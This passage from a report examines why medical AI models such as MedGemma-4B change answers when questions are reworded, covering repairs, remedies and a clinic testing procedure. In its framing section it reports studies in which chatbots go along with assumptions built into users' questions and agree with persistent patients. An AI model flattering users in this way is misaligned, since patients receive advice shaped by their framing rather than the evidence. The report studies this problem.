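The patch raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0, which changed the answer back to yes. It recovered 28% of the difference between the two margins, compared with an average of 8% for ten randomly chosen features. Feature 3818 therefore contributed to this flip, but most of the difference had other causes.

*PSF-Med* reports the same test on all 158 flipped pairs. Patching recovered an average of 44.8% of the difference and reversed 23 of the flips. Patching 158 pairs that had not flipped barely changed the margin. The LoRA paper describes only the pleural effusion case and lists the lack of a wider analysis as a limitation.

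The two papers also disagree about what the feature represents. According to *PSF-Med*, it responds to formal language and stays below 50 for casual questions such as "Does this show X?" In the LoRA paper, "Does this show pneumothorax?" raised it to 296, and the researchers concluded that it separates questions about presence from questions about ruling something out. Their main example contradicts this, because both questions about pleural fluid ask about presence. Another pair contradicts the formality explanation, because the feature was 140 for "Can you see a tumor?" and 0 for the more formal "Is there evidence of mass?" The patching results show that the feature can affect an answer, but its meaning is unknown.

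### How often MedGemma-4B flips

The LoRA paper justifies collecting FlipBank by saying that only 0.16% of pairs in benchmarks such as *PSF-Med* flip, but *PSF-Med* reports much higher flip rates for the same model.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.16% | Paraphrases that flipped, according to the LoRA paper |
| 4.8% | Paraphrases that flipped, MIMIC-CXR |
| 14.6% | Questions with a flip, 158 yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR |
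| 15.6% | Questions with a flip, all MIMIC-CXR questions in *PSF-Med* |

The last three figures are compatible. If one of a question's four paraphrases flips the answer, the flip rate is 25%, but the whole question counts as flipped. Questions about MIMIC-CXR average 4.65 paraphrases, so a flip rate of 4.8% means about 22 flips per 100 questions. Some questions flip more than once, so those 22 flips could easily be spread over 15 or 16 questions.

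The 0.16% flip rate does not fit the other figures. It would mean less than one flip for every 100 questions and about 37 flips among the 23,241 MIMIC-CXR paraphrases, too few to supply the 158 pairs in FlipBank. The LoRA paper does not explain the calculation. The researchers may have divided the 158 selected pairs by all of the roughly 92,000 paraphrases, which gives 0.17%, but that would count only the flips that passed FlipBank's filters. The best estimate for MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR is that about 5% of paraphrases, and 15% of questions, produce a flip.

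*Consistent but Dangerous* found that rewording flipped answers to 42.9% of 98 MIMIC-CXR questions. Each question had five paraphrases covering different kinds of change, including negation patterns, which probably explains part of the increase.

### Two repairs and their cost

The simpler repair, from *PSF-Med*, sets Feature 3818 to zero for every question. The other, from the LoRA paper, retrains a small part of the model.

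LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is a grid of parameters, LoRA replaces it with $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow grids whose product has the same shape as $W$. Retraining a 2,560 by 2,560 grid would mean adjusting about 6.6 million numbers. The researchers chose a width of 16, so $B$ and $A$ together have about 82,000. The additions to layers 15 to 19 contained 4.38 million numbers in total, or about 0.1% of the model.

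Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained the addition only to give the same answer to both wordings. The model learned to answer yes to every question, and its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%. They then rewarded correct answers as well. If $p$ and $p'$ are the yes-or-no probabilities for the two wordings and $y$ is the correct answer, the training minimised

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p\,\|\,p')+D(p'\,\|\,p)\right]-\log p(y)-\log p'(y)$$

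The first term, based on a measure of difference called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The other two terms grow as the correct answer becomes less probable. Training used 500 pairs of questions from MIMIC-CXR.

| Repair and test set | Questions with a flip, before / after (%) | Accuracy, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero, MIMIC-CXR | 15.6 / 10.8 | 78.2 / 76.9 |
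| Feature set to zero, PadChest | 42.4 / 33.8 | 69.1 / 67.6 |
| LoRA, MIMIC-CXR | 14.6 / 4.4 | 84.2 / 82.3 |
| LoRA, PadChest | 13.6 / 7.8 | 66.4 / 69.4 |

LoRA prevented more flips. On MIMIC-CXR, questions with a flip fell from 23 to 7 out of 158, and correct answers fell from 133 to 130. The loss of three answers could be chance, but with so few questions the true drop in accuracy could be several percentage points. The average difference in margin between two wordings also fell, from 1.63 to 0.33, so the model's confidence became more stable even where its answer had not flipped. The improvement on PadChest is encouraging because the training included no X-rays from that collection.

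The search for Feature 3818 contributed less to this success than the paper's title implies. The researchers chose layers 15 to 19 because the feature was at layer 17, but training layers 0 to 10 reduced the difference in margins by 86%, compared with 80% for the chosen layers. Training layers 5 to 9, which they picked at random, reduced it by 84%.

### Whether the repaired model still uses the X-ray

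LoRA could have reduced flips by making the model rely less on the image. *Consistent but Dangerous* tested this on 98 MIMIC-CXR questions, using two versions of MedGemma-4B trained for consistency. The last column is the sum of the paper's "dangerous" and "worst" groups.

| Version | Questions with a flip (%) | Same answer without the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9 | 55 |
| LoRA in layers 15 to 19 | 20.4 | 65 |
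| LoRA in all 34 layers | 4.1 | 81 |

For this model, greater consistency came with less dependence on the image, but this is not a general rule. On PadChest, the same kind of training raised LLaVA-Rad's flip rate from 1.5% to 25% of questions and lowered the share of its answers that stayed the same without the image from 99% to 65%.

The paper describes this training as rewarding only consistency, so its results may not apply to the version that was also trained to be correct. That version scored 82.3% on a test whose correct answers were split evenly between yes and no. It could have scored that high without the images only if the questions contained strong clues, as they did in the chest X-ray benchmark that Asadi and colleagues used. It probably still uses the X-rays, but the LoRA paper reports no test with the images removed.

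*PSF-Med* did run that test on the simpler repair, which sets Feature 3818 to zero. The share of answers that stayed the same when the image was replaced with a blank one fell from 66.4% to 63.1%, and the share that changed when it was replaced with another patient's X-ray rose from 30.8% to 32.4%. The simpler repair prevented fewer flips, but these results are direct evidence that it did not prevent them by making the model ignore the image.

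## Why the answer changes with the wording, and what reduces it

The search inside MedGemma-4B found a feature that could change an answer, but not how training made the model sensitive to wording. The possible causes are easier to see in a much smaller program, where a reader can check every number.

### A classifier with five numbers

Suppose a hospital builds a classifier that estimates the risk of opioid misuse from four terms in a patient's note. Each term has a weight. The program adds the weights of the terms it finds to a fixed starting value, the intercept, and converts the total $z$ into a probability $p$:

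$$z=-0.8+1.2\,x_{\text{abuse}}+0.3\,x_{\text{dependence}}+0.4\,x_{\text{back pain}}+0\,x_{\text{lumbago}},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the note contains the term and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5.

The 2019 figure in *Science* exchanged the alcohol term and the back-pain term together. Four notes separate their effects.

| Terms in the note | Score | Probability |
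|---|---|---|
| "back pain" and "abuse" | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| "lumbago" and "abuse" | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| "back pain" and "dependence" | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| "lumbago" and "dependence" | −0.5 | 0.38 |

Replacing both terms lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.38. The alcohol term accounts for 0.9 of the 1.3-point fall in the score, and the back-pain term for 0.4. If the program flags patients above 0.5, only the alcohol term affects the decision, because both notes with "abuse" are above the cut-off and both notes with "dependence" are below it. With a cut-off of 0.65, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" alone would remove the flag from the patient with "abuse" in his note.

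A real classifier gets its weights from training notes, and several features of those notes could produce numbers like these.

### Rare words and billing codes

The weight of 0 for "lumbago" may only reflect how rarely the word appeared in the training notes. Suppose 4,000 training notes mention back pain and six mention lumbago, and half the patients in each group misuse opioids. The weights are on the log-odds scale, and the standard error of the estimated log-odds is $\sqrt{1/a+1/b}$, where $a$ patients misuse opioids and $b$ don't. This is about 0.03 for "back pain" and 0.82 for "lumbago", so a true weight of 0.4 for "lumbago" would be hard to distinguish from 0. Many training methods also penalise large weights, so a word with six examples tends to stay near 0 whatever its meaning.

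An LLM has no single weight for each word and can use the surrounding text, but it also learns less about words that are rare in its training text. Brand names of drugs, for example, are far rarer there than generic names, and most of the models that Gallifant and colleagues tested were less accurate with brand names. Rarity could explain this, but memorised exam questions could also account for part of the loss in accuracy.

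Training also needs a label for each patient, such as "misuses opioids" or "does not". Reading thousands of records to assign these labels is expensive, so developers often take them from billing codes, which hospitals choose partly to get paid. Finlayson and colleagues describe advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. The society recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. A model trained on those codes would learn from patients who have metabolic syndrome but are labelled as not having it.

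Billing codes can also make a model depend on particular words. If the hospital's software inserts each code's official name into the note, the phrase "alcohol dependence" predicts the matching code almost perfectly. "Drinks a bottle of vodka a day and shakes every morning" predicts it less well, although it describes the illness in more detail. A model that relies on the official names would score well on a test that takes its correct answers from the same codes. Finlayson and colleagues explain the financial incentives but do not measure how often codes are wrong, so we can't tell from their article how much wording sensitivity comes from billing codes.

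### When a word stands in for a clinic

Doctors in the same department often use the same terms, and their patients often have similar levels of risk. A model can then learn to treat a term as a sign of risk when it actually indicates the department. In an invented example, a pain clinic and a general ward each treat 1,000 patients with alcohol problems. Doctors at the clinic usually write "abuse", while those on the ward usually write "dependence".

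| | Notes with "abuse" | Of these, misuse opioids | Notes with "dependence" | Of these, misuse opioids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain clinic | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| General ward | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

A model given only the words will estimate the risk at 34% for "abuse" and 16% for "dependence". Both figures are correct as predictions about these 2,000 patients. They differ by about 1.0 on the log-odds scale, close to the 0.9 difference between the two weights in the small classifier.

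Suppose someone replaces "abuse" with "dependence" in one patient's note. The model's estimate falls from 34% to 16%, but the patient's risk is still 40% if he attends the pain clinic and 10% if he is on the ward. Statisticians distinguish two quantities here. $P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{"dependence"})$ is the risk among patients whose doctors wrote the word, whereas $P(\text{misuse}\mid do(\text{"dependence"}))$ is the risk after someone puts the word into a note regardless of what the doctor would have written. The model has learned the first, but the correct answer in a rewording test is the second.

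The confusion causes errors even when nobody tampers with the wording. If a doctor moves from the pain clinic to the ward and keeps writing "abuse", the model will estimate her new patients' risk at 34% when it is 10%. Using a model on notes from a later period can have the same effect. American psychiatry dropped both diagnoses in 2013, so a model trained on older notes may associate the terms with the prescribing habits of those years.

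The same swap can also justify a different answer. If doctors choose "dependence" only for patients who meet more criteria, the edited note describes a sicker patient, and the estimate should change. Whether the changed answer is an error therefore depends on why doctors choose the word. A developer can start by comparing the two terms within each department. In the table, the difference disappears, so the word adds no information once the department is known. If the difference remained, the word might carry clinical information or reflect something else the developer had not recorded.

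### Questions that suggest an answer

Most chatbots have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. Developers often add training on people's ratings of the replies. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, a model could learn to accept any assumption in a question.

Current chatbots respond to such assumptions. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same clinical trial summaries with positive and negative questions about the treatment, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another LLM judged whether each reply described the treatment's effect on the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Replies to opposite framings agreed in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question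 twice.

Most of the disagreement was therefore run-to-run variation, and framing added about four percentage points. That figure may be slightly too high or too low, because the comparison repeated only the positive question, and replies to negative questions might vary more or less. The difference grew to nearly eight points in four-message conversations, where the patient kept pressing the same view and finally thanked the model for advice it may not have given. Everyday language produced about as much agreement as technical language.

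*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, finance and medicine. In the multiple-choice version, the models answered 55–62% of neutral questions correctly. They scored 70–90% when the question named the correct option and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. These results pool the three subjects, and only 100 of the cases were medical.

Larger models followed the suggestion less often. With no extra argument attached, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.4% when the question named the correct option and 34.3% when it named a wrong one. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 67.3% and 61.0%. The smaller model scored higher when the suggestion was correct only because it followed suggestions more often.

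Neither study tested the same model before and after instruction tuning, so neither can show that tuning caused the effect. Ordinary text prediction could also produce it, since people who write "This is X, correct?" often get a yes. Asking both versions of one model the same questions would help separate these explanations.

### Why flips gather in borderline cases

The same change of wording matters more to some patients than to others. Let $m$ be the distance between a case's score and the cut-off, and suppose that each rewrite shifts the score by a random amount that averages zero, follows a normal distribution and has standard deviation $s$. The answer flips when the shift carries the score past the cut-off, which happens with probability

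$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The table takes $s=0.5$ and a cut-off at a probability of 0.5.

| Case | Distance $m$ | Original probability | Chance that one rewrite flips it | Chance that at least one of nine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.1 | 0.52 | $\Phi(-0.2)$ = 42% | 99% |
| Far | 1.5 | 0.82 | $\Phi(-3)$ = 0.1% | 1% |

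If 15% of cases were near and 85% far, about 6% of all rewrites would cause a flip, and about 16% of cases would flip at least once. A mixture like this could explain why most exam questions in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* were stable and the flips were concentrated in a few.

The formula doesn't cover changes that always move the score in the same direction. Replacing "abuse" with "dependence" in the small classifier always subtracts 0.9 from the score, so it changes the classification of every patient who starts between 0 and 0.9 above the cut-off, and no others.

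Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested whether flips gather near the cut-off. They used a version of MedGemma-4B that they had trained to be more consistent, and 861 yes-or-no questions about PadChest X-rays, each with about five paraphrases. Their measure of closeness was entropy, which is highest when yes and no are equally probable:

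$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

In a random pair of one flipped question and one stable question, the flipped one had the higher entropy about 82% of the time. This statistic, the AUROC, is 50% for a measure no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one. It was also 82% on 196 MIMIC-CXR questions and 83% for a retrained version of LLaVA-Rad. Removing paraphrases that might have changed the question's meaning made almost no difference.

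Because these results compare questions within one model, they show that an uncertain answer is more likely than a confident one to change with the wording, which averages across models could not show. But the 82% figure still allows for some confident answers to flip. The researchers do not claim that the chance of a flip rises steadily with entropy, so the exact curve in the formula remains untested. The size of the rewording also matters. *PSF-Med* reports that the distance between two questions' embeddings helps predict whether the answer will flip, which would fit a larger $s$ for larger changes.

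In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, replacing the correct option with "None of the options is correct". The models went wrong more often on questions where they had been uncertain before the change. Because the test changed the options rather than the wording of the question, it supports only the general idea that uncertain answers change more easily.

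Flips in borderline cases can matter, even though two doctors might also disagree about those patients. A borderline case is one with a score close to the cut-off, which need not be close to 50%. The Wisconsin screener's cut-off is 0.05, and a small shift in a score near it decides whether doctors see an alert. Finlayson and colleagues add that borderline cases suit people who want to manipulate a system, because it is hard to prove what the correct answer was.

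### Mapping terms to a standard vocabulary

A hospital can use a program to replace medical terms in a note with standard codes before a model processes it. If "back pain" and "lumbago" share a code, swapping one for the other cannot change a classifier's score.

Giving "abuse" and "dependence" the same code would remove the other difference, but the model would lose information. In the example of the two departments, it would estimate every patient's risk at 25%, and its predictions for those patients would become less accurate. Where doctors had used the terms to indicate severity, the model would lose that information too. The loss is worse in the Wisconsin software when its negation detector is off, because a patient who denies heroin misuse can then get the same code as one who misuses heroin.

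The best recent result for this approach comes from drug names. In a 2025 test by Gao and colleagues, TxAgent, which looks up a drug's record by brand or generic name, scored almost the same with both. No remedy has come closer to complete protection, but public lists match brand names to ingredients unusually well, and TxAgent differs from ordinary LLMs in other ways.

Doctors' descriptions of symptoms are harder to match. In the multiple sclerosis notes that Hier and colleagues studied, three dictionary programs missed far more problems than GPT-5.2 did when it read the notes directly. If a program passed only codes to the model, the model would not receive the problems the program had missed.

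Mapping also doesn't change sentence order, tone or the form of a question. Alkaeed concludes from earlier tests that LLMs generally tolerate simple synonyms better than changes in structure, and *PSF-Med* found the fewest flips for synonyms. A standard vocabulary is therefore most useful for small classifiers that treat each word separately, and for names that are rare in a model's training data.

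### Training on paraphrases

Developers can also train a model on several wordings of each question and reward it for answering them all the same way. With this method, Sadanandan and Behzadan cut the share of MIMIC-CXR questions whose answers flipped with the wording by about 70%, but they also had to reward correct answers to stop the model from answering yes to everything.

Their later study of entropy used a similar repair with 2,000 training examples, and the share of PadChest questions with a flip fell from 74% to 13%. The 74% figure is far above other estimates for MedGemma-4B, possibly because the questions came from a collection that the paper calls a flip bank. The repair's effect on accuracy depended on the hospital and on how much of the model the researchers retrained.

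| Version of MedGemma-4B | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR (%) | Accuracy, PadChest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 78.7 |
| Retrained in layers 15 to 19 | 80.6 | 91.4 |
| Retrained in all 34 layers | 84.2 | 66.2 |

The version with five retrained layers became less accurate on MIMIC-CXR, the source of all the training questions, and more accurate on PadChest. Chance played a large part, since accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92% when the researchers trained five copies that differed only in their random starting point. A hospital would have to test the particular copy it planned to use, because that copy's accuracy can be far from the published average for the method.

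Counts in the same paper suggest that the trained model also often gave the same answer to opposite questions. Of the 4,251 paraphrases, 750 changed the question's meaning, for example from "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?" Such a change should reverse a yes-or-no answer. With about five paraphrases per question, those 750 must have involved at least 150 or so questions, but only 114 questions flipped for any reason. This isn't proof, because some of the 750 changes may have been too mild to reverse the answer.

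Paraphrase training usually needs questions with known answers, which are expensive in medicine. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) avoids this need by having a model answer many versions of a prompt and then training it towards its own most common answer. On general tasks, adding more versions improved both performance and agreement. But if the most common answer to a medical question is wrong, training would remove the occasional correct answer and the disagreement that might have alerted a doctor.

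### Voting over several rewrites

A system can submit several wordings of each case to an unchanged model and choose the most common answer. *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications* (2025) describes this for a non-medical task with 15 rewrites per question. If eight answers are A, four are B and three are C, the system returns A, and the 53% agreement gives a rough measure of doubt.

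Voting helps least where flips are most common. In the near case from the formula, each rewrite has a 42% chance of landing on the wrong side of the cut-off, and the majority of nine independent rewrites is still wrong 31% of the time. In the far case, voting lowers the risk from 0.1% to almost zero, but the risk was already small. If all nine rewrites share the misleading word or the user's assumption, they are not independent, and voting helps even less.

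Having models vote across different interpretations of a question has produced modest results. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), the vote usually scored near or above the best single interpretation. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, voting slightly improved one version of Llama 3, but for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models without instruction tuning, it scored below the best single interpretation.

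A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model answer each MedQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers, or 13.4%, were incorrect. On a much harder set of questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were incorrect. The researchers repeated the same question instead of rewording it, so rewording might expose some of these errors, but if the model has firmly learned something false, both methods will probably miss it.

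Using different models doesn't remove the problem. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* reports that 34 LLMs agreed much more often on 169 radiology questions when they all received the same evidence. Their answers also became more reliable overall, but in a few cases most of the models still gave the same wrong answer.

Using 15 rewrites takes about 15 times as much computation, plus the computation needed to write them. The rewrites can also lose clinical facts. If an LLM changes "a sudden, terrible headache" to "a very bad headache" in eight of 15 versions, those eight may produce a majority for migraine, even though the other seven still include "sudden", the sign of a haemorrhage.

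### Declining to answer

A system can instead pass a case to a clinician when its answers to reworded versions of the question differ. Measuring the entropy of a single answer takes less computation and can also indicate which cases are likely to flip. When Sadanandan and Behzadan's retrained MedGemma-4B answered only the 80% of PadChest questions with the lowest entropy, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the share of questions with a flip fell from 12.1% to 5.7%.

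For 1,000 questions, that means a radiologist has to answer 200 without help from the model. The model would have answered about 60 of those incorrectly and 140 correctly. It still gets about 26 of the remaining 800 wrong. A stricter cut-off reduced the error rate to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 21% of the questions.

Declining to answer doesn't weaken the model's response to clinical facts, since its answers stay the same. But it depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong, and this varies greatly. Fazla and colleagues tested eight measures of uncertainty on a wider range of medical images. For the original MedGemma-4B, which answered 37% of the questions correctly, the best measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 58%. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, it reached 72%. The measures therefore worked worst on a model that was often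 wrong, which is where doctors would need them most. When the researchers removed the correct option, accuracy fell sharply but uncertainty barely rose.

Unanimous errors are even harder to catch because there is no disagreement to detect. Wang and colleagues' system checks whether the reasons behind the eight answers support one another, then retrieves evidence against the answer and asks the model to reconsider. The model changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its correct ones, so the challenge exposed only a minority of the errors. With a target error rate of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% for all 746 unanimous questions. That would mean withholding about 270 correct answers to avoid about 63 wrong ones.

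*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) shows the model its own answers to the different wordings and asks it to weigh them and choose one, rather than give up. On general questions, this improved the final answers even when people did not consider the question ambiguous. In medicine, the answers may disagree because the patient left something out, such as how quickly a headache began. That fact has to come from the patient, because asking the model again cannot supply it.

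## How to test a system for wording sensitivity before deployment

None of these remedies removes wording sensitivity completely, and some can lower a model's accuracy, so a hospital has to test the system it plans to use on cases like its own.

Hospitals usually can't inspect a commercial model's parameters, but they can change its input and see how the output changes. This is called behavioural testing. CheckList, a framework that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, uses invariance tests, directional expectation tests and minimum functionality tests, which are simple cases with an obvious correct answer. According to Alkaeed and colleagues, people who used CheckList found about three times as many bugs as people who didn't.

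*What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) changed only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 hospital admission notes and compared the predictions of three classifiers. The classifiers had learned from the same notes, and their accuracy scores, which were within two percentage points of one another, did not show how differently they responded to these changes. PubMedBERT scored highest but was the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. CORe's estimates of the risk of death depended strongly on age, whereas BioBERT's hardly changed until the patient was over 90.

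The researchers did not mark the predictions right or wrong, because a medical record shows only one of the courses a patient's care could have taken. This kept past misdiagnoses from distorting the results. As a result, their test can detect a changed prediction, but a clinician has to judge whether the change was justified.

### The procedure

Those three classifiers are now out of date, but the method also works for current systems. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 patient messages a year and wants an LLM to sort them into emergency, same-day and routine care. It could test the system as follows:

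1. Define the decision that the system will influence, and the harm that each kind of wrong answer could do.
2. Draw a random sample of the clinic's own past messages, and add extra borderline ones.
3. Collect the different wordings that local patients and clinicians use for the same facts.
4. Have clinicians confirm that each rewrite keeps the meaning of the original.
5. Set the pass marks before anyone sees a result.
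6. Put the originals and the rewrites through the whole system, including its instructions.
7. Submit the identical originals again, to measure run-to-run variation.
8. Run must-change tests on the same messages.
9. Repeat the test after every change to the model or its instructions.

### Choosing messages and wordings

The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. A wrong "routine" label may cause only a short delay if a nurse reads every message within an hour, but it could leave a patient with a haemorrhage waiting two weeks if the system books the appointments itself.

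The test should include extra borderline messages because their answers are the most likely to flip. These extra messages distort the overall flip rate, so the clinic has to correct for them. Suppose borderline messages make up 5% of the messages the clinic normally receives but half of the test, and that rewrites flip 12% of them and 1% of the others. The flip rate in the test is 6.5%. Among the clinic's normal messages, it would be 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.6%.

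Past messages are the best source of wordings to test. They show how local patients describe breathlessness, which abbreviations local doctors use and which mistakes people make when they write in a second language. An LLM can then use a list of these phrases to reword the test inputs. Phrases the LLM invents are less useful, and so are random typing errors such as "pastV".

Two clinicians should compare each rewrite with its original, without seeing the system's answers. If they agree that a rewrite changes a clinical fact, it may still be useful as a must-change test. If they disagree, the clinic should leave it out. This check takes time. In the exam-question study by Alkaeed and colleagues, one clinician spent three weeks checking 1,776 rewrites. For MedPerturb, Gourabathina and colleagues paid medical students $60 an hour, and each text took a student about five minutes. With 800 texts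 and three students per text, that comes to about 200 hours and $12,000, and experienced doctors would cost more.

### Running the whole system

The deployed system includes the LLM, its instructions, the temperature setting, any dictionary of medical terms, and the software that turns a reply into a triage category. Each part can cause or hide a change in output, so testing the LLM alone may give the wrong result.

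Harada's experiment with reworded instructions shows that such a test could miss unusable responses. The models had to return their answers in a fixed format that software could read. At the last stage of the emergencies, 27% of gpt-oss's responses were unusable, and extra instructions intended to stabilise its answers increased that share to 40%. The same instructions reduced the average change in Gemma's answers by 27% and barely affected the other two models, so a remedy that works for one model may fail for another.

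Harada excluded unusable responses from the comparison of answers and counted them separately. The clinic should do the same, because a system that returns nothing when a patient rewords a message hasn't flipped its answer but has still failed to triage the patient.

### Allowing for run-to-run variation

Suppose 9% of rewrites and 4% of identical reruns change the answer. The clinic can attribute the difference of 5 percentage points to the rewording.

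A paired comparison makes the estimate more precise. The clinic runs each of 400 messages three times, first twice in its original wording and then once as a rewrite. It then compares the second and third answers with the first.

| | Rerun gives the same answer | Rerun changes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite gives the same answer | 358 | 6 | 364 |
| Rewrite changes the answer | 26 | 10 | 36 |
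| Total | 384 | 16 | 400 |

The difference comes entirely from the 32 messages for which only one of the two later answers changed. If $b$ is the number that changed only for the rewrite, $c$ the number that changed only for the rerun, and $n$ the number of messages, then

$$\text{excess}=\frac{b-c}{n}=\frac{26-6}{400}=5\%,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 1.4\%$$

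The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 7.7 points. If the clinic had used one set of 400 messages for the reruns and a different set for the rewrites, the interval would run from 1.6 to 8.4. Using the same messages for both narrows the interval because answers to a difficult message tend to be unstable under both reruns and rewrites, and comparing the two within each message cancels out much of that shared instability.

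Subtraction can still miss an effect in borderline cases. Let $p$ be the chance that the system answers "emergency" to the original message and $q$ the chance that it gives the same answer to the rewrite. Two runs of the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A run of the original and a run of the rewrite disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.5, both formulas give 0.5 whatever the value of $q$. A rewrite that raised the chance of "emergency" from 50% to 90% would therefore produce no excess flips.

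Testers can run the original and reworded prompts many times and compare how often each answer appears. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) adapted this method to free-text answers in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They collect several answers to each prompt and use embeddings to measure how similar the answers are. If the rewording has no effect, answers to the original prompt should be about as similar to answers to the reworded one as they are to each other.

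To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they use a permutation test. A program shuffles all the answers into two random groups, measures the difference between the groups, and repeats this many times. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, then

$$p\text{-value}=\frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

Shuffling reuses answers that the tester already has, so it needs no further runs of the model.

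The clinic can apply the same test to triage categories. If the system answers "emergency" in nine of ten runs of the original and five of ten runs of the rewrite, about 14% of shuffles would produce a gap at least that large. Ten runs of each version are therefore too few to tell whether the rewording affected the answers for a single message. Comparing categories also avoids embeddings, which represent negation poorly. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that their test can detect only changes that affect the chosen measure of similarity.

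### Why ten rewrites of one message are not ten messages

A clinic that writes ten versions of each of 100 messages would greatly overstate its evidence if it reported a flip rate "based on 1,000 tests". If one rewrite of a borderline message flips the answer, the others probably will too, and ten rewrites of a clear-cut message may only confirm that it was clear-cut.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if flips on the same message are unrelated and 1 if all its rewrites flip or none do. With $N$ rewrites in total and $m$ per message, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative is

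$$N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the earlier example of near and far cases, 15% of cases had a 42% chance of flipping with each rewrite and the rest had a 0.1% chance, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.37. Testing 100 messages with 10 rewrites each would then give as much information as about 230 independent tests. Testing 500 messages with two rewrites each would take the same number of runs but give as much information as about 730. More rewrites per message mainly help testers find which kinds of wording cause flips.

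The simplest way to analyse the results is to calculate a flip rate for each message and average the rates, treating each message as one observation. Another option is mixed-effects regression, which accounts for the grouping of answers. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* used it to analyse four LLMs' replies to questions that varied in how serious the illness was and how anxious the patient sounded.

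### How many messages are enough

Suppose the clinic tests one rewrite of each of 300 independent messages and finds no flips. The true flip rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no flips would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, so the test rules out a rate of 1% with only about 95% confidence. After $n$ such tests with no flips, the upper 95% confidence limit on the flip rate is about $3/n$.

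| Messages tested, with no flips | Highest plausible flip rate (95% confidence) | Messages affected per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

Even after a perfect result on 300 test messages, a clinic that receives 10,000 messages a year could have about 100 patients a year, or two a week, who would have received different advice if they had worded their message differently. The real number could be much lower, and some of the changes in advice would be harmless.

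With one flip in 300 messages, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the clinic would need to test roughly 470 messages in total and find no more than one flip. If the clinic's pass mark is an upper limit of 1%, it should probably test more than 300 messages from the start.

Emergencies need a sample of their own. If only 30 of the 300 messages describe emergencies and none of those flips, the true flip rate for emergencies could still be as high as 9.5%. The clinic may have to collect emergency messages from several years, or from other clinics, to get a useful estimate of the system's most dangerous errors.

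### Direction and harm

A flip from "emergency" to "routine" could kill a patient, whereas the opposite flip usually wastes time and money. A flip rate counts both equally. Two systems that answer every original message correctly could therefore have the same flip rate on the rewritten messages, even if one is more dangerous to patients.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies changed to routine care | 2 | 10 |
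| Routine cases changed to emergency care | 28 | 10 |
| Total flips | 30 | 20 |
| Harm score, if a missed emergency counts 50 times as much | 128 | 510 |

System B has fewer flips but does more harm. The weight of 50 is debatable, but B is worse as long as a missed emergency counts for more than 2.25 needless referrals. Trying a range of weights shows whether the comparison depends on the exact number.

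A harm score shouldn't be the only pass mark, because a system could offset several missed emergencies by making very few needless referrals. The clinic could set separate limits on missed emergencies, needless referrals and the excess flip rate. It has to choose these limits in advance. Otherwise, a team that has already spent months on a system may be tempted to choose limits the system already meets.

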